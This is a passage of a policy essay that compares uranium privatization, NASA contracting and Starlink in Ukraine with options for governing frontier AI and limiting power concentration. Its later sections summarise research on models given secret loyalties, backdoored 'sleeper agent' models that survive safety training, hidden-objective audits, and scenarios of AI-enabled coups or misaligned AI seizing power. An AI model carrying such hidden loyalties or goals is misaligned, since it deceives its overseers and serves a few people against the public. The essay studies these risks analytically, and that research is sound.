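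Critics pointed out USEC's conflict of interest before the sale. Falkenrath (1996) wrote that USEC had a strong commercial interest in remaining the only American agent and was trying to distract attention from this conflict. Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed privatization from inside the government. He later wrote in *Globalization and Its Discontents* that his staff had discovered a secret agreement in which USEC turned down a Russian offer of larger deliveries and paid to keep the offer quiet. Stiglitz may be biased because he lost the argument over privatization, but his account describes behaviour one would expect from a company in USEC's position.

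Congress authorised the sale in 1996 on eight conditions, according to *Obama Nominee's Past Includes Botched Privatization of Uranium Company* (Harper's, 2009). The U.S. Code required the sale to provide for the company's long-term viability. The government sold its shares to the public in July 1998, and the Treasury received about $1.9 billion.

In 1999 USEC threatened to resign as agent unless it got up to $200 million in federal aid, arguing that the Russian deal was a financial burden. The Arms Control Association's *After Stumble, 'HEU Deal' Back on Track* reports that USEC dropped the threat on 1 December without getting the money. Russia's minister for nuclear energy, Yevgeny Adamov, said in a speech that Russia did not see why the agreement should make up for USEC's inefficiency (Government Executive, 2001).

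Thomas Neff, the physicist who first proposed the purchase, argued in the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that the Department of Energy had run enrichment without a strong profit motive, to support domestic supply and non-proliferation. *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'*, also from the Arms Control Association, defended USEC, arguing that the company's interests supported the programme and that only USEC had the customers, stocks and trained staff to handle so much material.

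The purchase eventually succeeded. By 2013 Russia had diluted all 500 tonnes, as the interviewer notes in Columbia Climate School's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026). The conflict of interest caused quarrels and perhaps delays, but it did not stop one of the most successful disarmament programmes in history. It helped that officials could count tonnes and shipments and could appoint another agent, though replacing USEC would have been expensive.

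USEC did much worse than the agreement. It closed its Ohio plant in 2001 and its Kentucky plant in 2013, filed for bankruptcy in March 2014, and emerged that September as Centrus Energy. Its plants had used an old process that needed enormous amounts of electricity, and it could not finance a modern replacement. Demand for nuclear fuel also fell after the Fukushima accident.

It is uncertain whether public ownership would have done better. In 1985, the Department of Energy had cancelled its own plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges, the more efficient method. But a government can accept a loss each year to keep a domestic supply, while a private company that keeps losing money eventually has to stop.

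The United States now has one commercial enrichment plant, owned by Urenco, a European consortium. The British and Dutch governments own two-thirds of Urenco, so American privatization left the country's main domestic supply partly owned by foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service reports that the plant has about 8 percent of the world's capacity and Russia has about 43 percent. In 2024 American power companies bought 20 percent of their enrichment from Russia and 19 percent from the Urenco plant.

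Congress banned Russian uranium imports from August 2024 but allowed exceptions until the end of 2027, some of which Centrus has received. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to build new enrichment plants. The government sold USEC for roughly $3.8 billion in today's money, so it has not yet spent more on rebuilding the industry than it earned from the sale. But it has gone more than a decade without a secure American supplier.

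USEC's conflict of interest is a more useful warning for AI than its bankruptcy, because USEC was a weak company with ageing plants and the leading AI developers are growing quickly. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to limit training runs and Washington asked OpenAI to administer the limits in the United States. OpenAI would know more than most agencies about how to do the job, but it would be measuring its own projects as well as its rivals'. Officials would also find it much harder to verify compliance than to count shipments of uranium.

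### NASA's fixed-price programmes

NASA traditionally bought rockets on cost-plus contracts, under which it paid the contractor's expenses plus a fee, and closely supervised the design. In 2006, for carrying cargo to the International Space Station, it instead offered companies fixed payments for reaching agreed milestones. The companies also had to invest their own money, but they would own the vehicles and could sell flights to other customers.

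SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 rocket under this programme. NASA then used a computer model to estimate what the rocket would have cost under its usual approach, and revised the figures after its staff visited the company. The first two rows below come from NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011). The third row is the cost-plus figure without the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected costs, which the fixed-price figure also leaves out.

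| Estimate, in 2010 dollars | Commercial approach | NASA's usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $1.7 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Revised estimate | $443 million | $1,383 million |
| Revised estimate, counting the same items | $443 million | $900 million |

On a like-for-like basis, NASA's usual approach costs about twice as much as a fixed-price one, though people who quote the revised figures can claim that it costs three times as much. The twofold difference is itself partly an assumption, because the analysts assumed in the model that a fixed-price team would be efficient, with stable requirements and no government oversight, and that a cost-plus team would be less efficient, with changing requirements. According to a separate NASA presentation, the model's database contained no commercial projects.

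SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence. The company said it spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9, which is less than every estimate in the table, and NASA said it had verified the figure. SpaceX credited its small workforce and its practice of making parts itself. It estimated that each dollar of work sent to a subcontractor cost $3 to $5 after overheads and profit. NASA did not analyse the difference in detail, so this explanation is the company's own.

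NASA later bought 31 cargo missions from SpaceX and Orbital ATK for $5.9 billion, or about $191 million each, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station*.

Carrying astronauts was a harder test. In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. SpaceX's Crew Dragon carried its first crew in May 2020. Boeing's Starliner followed four years later, and several of its thrusters failed on the way to the station. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and its two astronauts returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after more than nine months in space. The Space Review puts Boeing's losses from cost overruns at $2 billion.

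The same kind of contract therefore produced a success and an expensive failure. Fixed prices made Boeing pay most of the cost of its failure, but they did not prevent it. Nor did they protect NASA completely, since its inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the original prices. Paying for two spacecraft protected NASA better than fixed prices did.

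NASA lost that protection when Starliner failed. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would start retiring Dragon. He withdrew the threat within hours. NASA had a contract and a low price, but no other American spacecraft could then take a crew to the station.

NASA's method of paying fixed sums for milestones suits some of what a government wants from AI. Officials could pay for a tool that finds a given class of software flaw, or for a data centre that passes a break-in test. It is much harder to define a milestone for safe behaviour. NASA can easily check whether a capsule has docked, and the capsule's mission ends when it lands, but a model continues to get new users and new tasks.

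Space launch also differs from advanced AI in its risk to outsiders. Most of the harm from a failed launch falls on the crew, the company and its customer. American law requires launch companies to insure against damage to other people, generally up to $500 million, and since 1988 it has let the government cover some of the damage above the insured amount if Congress provides the money. Nobody can set a comparable ceiling on the harm from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

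### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX also owns Starlink, a satellite internet network. It sent terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on them to communicate, fly drones and aim artillery. People often conflate two stories about what Musk did that September.

Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to enable Starlink coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there during the attack, but Isaacson corrected this soon after publication because coverage had never been on.

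The second case concerns Kherson, a region in southern Ukraine that the army was trying to retake in 2022. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in parts of the region. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* attributes this account to three unnamed people. Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary, and the affected area probably included Russian-held territory. Troops lost contact, drones went blind, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav failed. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* gives the reported motive as fear of nuclear escalation.

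SpaceX says the report is inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. The Pentagon declined to comment. Reuters could not establish whether American officials discussed the outage with Musk afterwards, according to the version of its article in The Asian Age (2025). The refusal over Crimea is well established, while the Kherson order is a serious allegation from several sources.

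Even the undisputed facts show a private executive deciding how far an army at war could use a system it depended on. Musk had reason to fear escalation, and American officials shared that fear that autumn. But neither Ukrainians nor Americans could vote him out. He later said he would have enabled coverage near Crimea if President Biden had ordered it, which Biden had not.

SpaceX had no Pentagon contract for service in Ukraine at the time. The Pentagon announced one in June 2023, and it also buys a military version of the network called Starshield. A contract signed before the crisis can solve most of this problem by specifying where and when a satellite link must work. A contract can secure access to an AI model that a company hosts in the same way. But a model can refuse a task or do it badly, unlike a satellite link, which carries whatever message an officer sends. A guarantee of service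 would therefore not settle a disagreement like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was about what the model would do once it was running.

### The same four questions for frontier AI

| Case | Could the government specify what it wanted? | Was there a civilian market? | Could anyone lock up the key material? | Who bore the risk of disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium production, 1942–46 | The product, but not the plant | No | Yes | The government |
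| Private nuclear power, from 1954 | Largely, through licences and inspections | Yes, for electricity | Yes, and officials could measure it | Owners up to a cap, at first with government help; the public beyond it |
| Uranium enrichment, from 1998 | Shipments yes, a healthy industry no | Yes, but with few customers | Yes | Shareholders lost money; the country lost a supplier |
| NASA's cargo and crew flights, from 2006 | Yes, and it could test the result | Yes for rockets, little for crew flights | Mostly, since few could build the hardware | Crews and companies, with some public cover |
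| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 | Yes, but no Pentagon contract did | Yes | SpaceX controlled it | Ukraine's soldiers |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Skills yes, safe conduct only in part | Yes, a very large one | Weights perhaps, methods not for long | Developers up to what they can pay; the public beyond it |

Frontier AI resembles plutonium mainly in the damage it might do. The biggest difference is that AI has a much larger civilian market. The government could keep nuclear technology to itself in 1946 because hardly anyone else was using it. A similar monopoly on AI today would take away tools that people and businesses already rely on.

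How well governments can control AI by restricting a key material could still change. A country cannot build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, however much physics it knows. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, since they are physical, scarce and hard to make. If training continues to need huge numbers of them, officials can count and guard them much as they do nuclear fuel. But controls modelled on nuclear security would protect much less than nuclear controls did in 1946 if open models stay only months behind the leading closed ones.

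Private nuclear power is the closest parallel to AI in terms of disaster risk, because in both industries the public bears any losses that companies cannot pay or are not required to pay. The law caps the liability of reactor owners but not of AI developers. However, Congress requires reactor owners to obtain a licence, buy insurance and help pay for accidents at one another's reactors, and it has imposed none of these requirements on AI developers.

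## Which arrangement concentrates power least

AI can also harm the public by giving the people who control it too much power over everyone else. This could happen even while the technology does exactly what its operators intend (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). In *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) says the most important question about language models is whether they will serve ordinary people or end up controlled by a few rich companies or governments.

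*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to govern and one too strong to restrain. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Private groups with AGI could leave the government with little authority, or the government could use AGI to watch and control everybody.

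### A company that outgrows the state

The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts, as its default outcome, that governments slow to adapt to AI will break up or shrink to a few core tasks. A company could then become very powerful without defying anyone, because courts, schools and armies would depend on its models. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, sees an early sign of this in today's market, where a handful of companies increasingly decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier. He takes the dangers of AI seriously but favors funding a research commons large enough to compete.

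A rising growth rate could widen the gap between a leading company and everyone else. Suppose a leader is one year ahead of a follower on the same path. If output doubles every year, the leader always has twice as much as the follower. But if output doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third, the leader has twice as much at first, then four times, then eight times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes this as one way a small early lead could turn into lasting dominance.

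Companies have held such power before. In the early 1800s Britain's East India Company had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. The company conquered Indian states, but Parliament could still restrain it because it needed a charter and its directors lived in London. In 1858 the Crown took over its rule in India.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Even dictators today need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to produce something to tax. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. A government that had automated its soldiers and officials and drew most of its revenue from AI would have much less reason to care whether its citizens cooperated.

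This cooperation mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers hesitated, which machines that obeyed only the president would not have done. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The parliament voted against the decree within hours, and Yoon lifted it.

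A democratic constitution is not enough to prevent this kind of abuse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems in different countries and finds that those in democracies, as well as autocracies, have features that help authoritarian rule. These features include pooled data, gaps in oversight and safeguards that are mostly for show, and they do not require advanced AI.

A state that buys its AI from private firms may stop needing its citizens, but it still needs a supplier, and the supplier can refuse. If the state owned the developer, that limit on its power would also disappear.

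### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compare a single project with the current handful. They define centralizing as merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. Either would take heavy government involvement, so their comparison comes close to the choice between a state project and private development. They treat "Western" as practically American because they expect no serious developers outside the United States and China. They look at how centralizing would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

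A single project would end the race between American companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could provide much of the same benefit. A merger would also remove the companies' competitive reason to scrutinise one another's models and publish safety research.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all American computing power might lengthen the US lead, which would allow more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralize too, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to pause. Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on the EA Forum's copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, doubts that pooling would speed up progress at all. He argues that progress depends on thousands of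 small decisions about hiring, data and debugging, so a badly run project with ten times the budget could achieve less than a good one. Hadshar tentatively agreed.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that centralizing would concentrate power, and they describe how:

- **Fewer rivals.** A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose its abuses.
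- **Less access.** Competing companies have to sell good models soon and cheaply to keep their customers. A monopolist could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself.
- **Closer ties to the government.** There is only one president, with limited time. The fewer projects there are, the more closely each will work with the White House, and the less independent the two will be.

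The government could require the project to serve many sellers and submit to outside checks. But a company has to sell good models to stay in business, whereas a monopoly would do so only because of a policy, which officials can reverse. Davidson and Hadshar say that if centralizing slowed the United States enough for China to keep up, power might end up less concentrated worldwide, but they give this possibility little weight.

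A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but it would also be a more tempting target, and rivals might attack it sooner, before its defences were ready. It could also have more staff for spies to recruit, for example if three companies with 100 employees each became a government project with 1,000. Davidson and Hadshar think the model weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them, and they don't know which effect is larger.

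They think nobody should be confident either way, but their best guess is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Much of this depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could accept their whole account of power and still prefer one project, if it would be substantially more careful.

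They also reject the argument that centralizing is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but a second developer can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build. To stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, a government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model.

### Bad apples and good ones

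The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on LessWrong who compared each new project to a draw from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. He thinks it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it, so one bad draw could be fatal, however many good ones came before. If each project independently has a 5 percent chance of producing a dangerous AI, the risk is 5 percent with one project and 26 percent with six, even if the projects are not racing.

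One author answered that a single careful developer might make the whole group safer. It could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or prove to regulators that current methods are dangerous. The table uses an assumed 40 percent chance that each project solves the problem, again independently of the others.

| Number of projects | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
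| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

Having more AI projects helps if only one needs to succeed, but hurts if a single failure would be catastrophic. The author thought the first consideration would matter more over the next few years, but that the second could matter more once AI can design weapons able to destroy the world. There is only limited evidence so far that good methods spread between projects, since rivals copied Anthropic's less demanding safety practices more readily than its promise to pause.

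The author later became more worried about racing and accepted that customers had kept using capable models that plainly lied to them. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

The same commenter argued that several projects are harder to guard than one, because a thief needs to succeed only once. If a thief has a 50 percent chance against one central project and a 33 percent chance against each of three companies, the chance of at least one theft from the companies is 70 percent. To match the single project, each company would have to cut the thief's chance to about 21 percent. This calculation overstates the difference if the companies share the same defences, because their defences would then tend to fail together. Davidson and Hadshar replied that the government could probably bring two to five projects up to RAND's level 4, and maybe level 5. If it can,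 the number of projects matters much less than whether officials insist on the standard.

The commenter and the authors also disagreed about control. The commenter doubted that regulators could restrain several developers without deciding who may train which model and when, and he considered such a system a form of centralization. The authors used "centralization" only for a single project that does all the training. The distinction matters for power because a regulator with a veto can stop a model but has no model of its own to use. The authors did concede that one project is easier to stop than many.

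### One trainer and many sellers

One proposal tries to combine the advantages of a single project with those of competing companies. A single Pre-Training Project would train the underlying models and test them for catastrophic risks, and the law would ban it from doing anything else. More than five private companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them. For a similar reason, many countries separate the operator of the electricity grid from the companies that sell power.

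This would end the domestic race in the most expensive stage of training while giving customers a choice of suppliers. The project could not charge them monopoly prices, spend its profits on lobbying or shape the products to suit itself. But it would get every new model first, and under the proposal it could build AI research agents for its own work. The sellers would depend on it for each new generation of models. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its limits once it had become very powerful, and a ban on selling doesn't solve that problem. Giving the sellers their own copies of the weights would help, though it would weaken security somewhat.

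### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson and Hadshar examined the danger of coups more closely in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), written with Lukas Finnveden. They argue that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy, because they would no longer need thousands of others to cooperate.

The simplest way to seize power with AI is for a head of state or a general to replace people with systems that obey only him. A developer's leaders could do this less visibly by giving their models a secret loyalty, an undetected tendency to serve particular people. Military robots with this loyalty might pass every security test and then take part in a coup after the army had deployed them. If AI systems also trained their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

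Leaders of a company or a government could also keep the best models to themselves. They would then have better plans, propaganda, weapons and hacking tools than anyone who might oppose them. A company already has this advantage briefly after training a new model, as does any agency that receives the model before the public.

Nobody has found a secret loyalty of this kind in a commercial model, but experiments suggest that one could survive ordinary safety work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In July 2025, users noticed a cruder case in xAI's Grok 4, which sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. This may have been unintended, and xAI changed its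 instructions to the model. Outsiders caught the behaviour because the model was on sale and showed its searches.

In another Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could send the model messages but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A regulator that can only use the finished product could easily miss a loyalty that someone had carefully hidden.

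Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A single state project would make buying from independent suppliers impossible. But competition does not guarantee the other safeguards, because a chief executive in a close race can use the hurry as an excuse to skip them.

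On LessWrong's page *AI-enabled coups*, a reader of the report adds that a coup attempt would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with weapons and could not let many people supervise it. Measures against human coups would therefore also help people who worry mainly about losing control of the AI.

### If the first developer became a world government

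Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an even more extreme concentration of power. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and by default it will follow those of the project's own leaders. If the AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm every other country. The project would then be a world government in practice, and it would decide whether to give any of that power back.

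Forethought thinks a private company is the developer least likely to gain too much power, because its home government starts with far more force, can watch what the company is doing, and can take it over if it becomes too strong. Parliament's eventual takeover of the East India Company's powers supports this view, but it came only after decades and a rebellion. If AI improves very rapidly, a government might have only months to act.

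If a company did get that far, the result could be worse than under a government. Corporate boards were not designed to govern a country and have not been tested at it. A chief executive might deceive the board or stop obeying it once he controlled the AGI. Even if the board kept control, ultimate power would belong to the largest shareholders. Forethought concludes that the more seriously one takes this scenario, the better a government-led project looks, preferably one shared by several democracies so that the others can oppose any member that turns authoritarian.

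Forethought supports its preference for a coalition with a rough calculation. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while moving from a few hundred million to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten or twenty. That is a good argument for avoiding a dictator, but it will not satisfy the billions of people outside the coalition. Forethought would promise them large benefits and credible protection of their countries' independence.

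The organisation holds these views weakly and does not claim that a government-led project is best overall. The views conflict less with its earlier verdict against centralizing than they seem to, because the earlier work is about whether to create a single project, while the later note is about who should lead if one is going to dominate. In both, the worst outcome is one person whom nobody else can overrule.

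*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a useful test for such scenarios by requiring an explanation of why the usual ways of correcting an abuse of power would fail. Forethought's explanation is speed, but the leading companies are still close together, with little sign that one is pulling far ahead.

### The case for trusting the state more

The people who lead AI companies answer to very few others. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of the votes in Meta, and Google's two founders together held slightly more than half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic's founders have arranged to hold a majority of the general shareholder votes. Customers who dislike these leaders' decisions can switch suppliers, but people who never bought the product have no say.

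Companies can also use their money to influence the rules. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. In August 2025 supporters of the AI industry, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stricter rules. Rival companies can therefore oppose one another in politics as well as in the market, but most voters cannot match their spending.

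A state faces opposition that a founder can avoid. Elections come on fixed dates, and a legislature can hold hearings, cut budgets and pass laws that the leader dislikes. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic within a month, and the Supreme Court made Truman return the steel mills in less than two months. No board has comparable independence from a founder who controls the votes. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a paper published by LawAI, argues that writers on the far future have underrated such ordinary liberal institutions, and that choosing good institutions may matter more than imagining the best possible future.

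These institutions are weakest in the areas that matter most for overseeing a secret programme. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies from within. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In 2013, less than four months before Edward Snowden's leaks began, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was watching them.

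| Question | Company under general law | Company under public direction | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect it? | Its board, its auditors and the evaluators it invites; courts and investigators in particular cases | The same people, and a regulator with a legal right of access | Inspectors general and congressional committees, as far as secrecy allows |
| Who can stop it? | Its executives and board; courts, if it breaks the law | The same people, and a regulator whose orders the company can challenge in court | The president; Congress, through laws and budgets; courts, if somebody has the right to sue |
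| Who can remove its leaders? | The board or the controlling shareholders, who may be the leaders themselves | Usually the same people, unless the law gives officials a say | The president; voters, by replacing the president; Congress, by impeachment |

Leaders are easiest to remove under the state project, because voters can eventually replace the president. But that president may appoint the project's leaders, set its secrecy rules and command the army that uses its models, and Congress has never removed a president by impeachment. A directed company is easiest to inspect and stop, since the regulator has no model of its own to protect and the company can challenge a bad order in court. Its leaders may still be impossible to remove. Congress could make removal easier by letting a court disqualify executives who deceive the regulator, as courts can already bar people from running listed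 companies after securities fraud.

This advantage disappears if the regulator becomes a partner. A president who can privately threaten a company and reward its cooperation with contracts may gain most of an owner's power without the oversight that Congress gives a public agency. Public direction of private companies spreads power only if the law specifies what officials may demand.

### The checks that would survive if AI did most of the work

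Checks that depend on people's labour would weaken the most. OpenAI's staff could overturn their board's decision in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. If AI did most of the research, a walkout would hardly slow the company down. Soldiers who hesitate and officials who resign in protest would lose influence in the same way, and fewer people would be able to notice and report wrongdoing.

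Courts and elections would still exist, but judges and voters have always needed other people to carry out their decisions. If the AI systems in an agency followed a court order over a minister's instruction, judges might become more powerful than they are now. If the systems followed the minister, they would not carry out the court's ruling. Budgets would remain a strong check as long as a state project needed money from Congress every year. Federal law normally makes agencies pass their earnings to the Treasury, and Congress would lose much of its control if it let an AI project keep what it earned.

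An independent rival with a comparable model would become more valuable. Its systems could look for hidden loyalties, defend other institutions against hacking and keep essential services running if the leading developer tried to use those services as leverage. A rival can do this only while the gap between the developers is small and they are independent. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, so counting them as two independent developers overstates their separation.

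Physical control would also last, because AI still needs chips and electricity. A government could require several people from different institutions to approve the use of the largest data centres, so that no single leader could direct them all. This rule would have to be in place before machines under one person's command replaced the data centres' human guards and operators.

Soldiers and civil servants can now block a coup by refusing to take part, and an AI that refuses to help could replace some of that protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's rules against helping a coup would work this way. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, the Pentagon could exclude a supplier because its model refused. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would not cover a coup, but a president attempting one would insist that his orders were lawful, as Yoon did. Congress could decide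 in advance which orders a military model must refuse, and require more than one institution to consent before anyone retrains the model to obey them.
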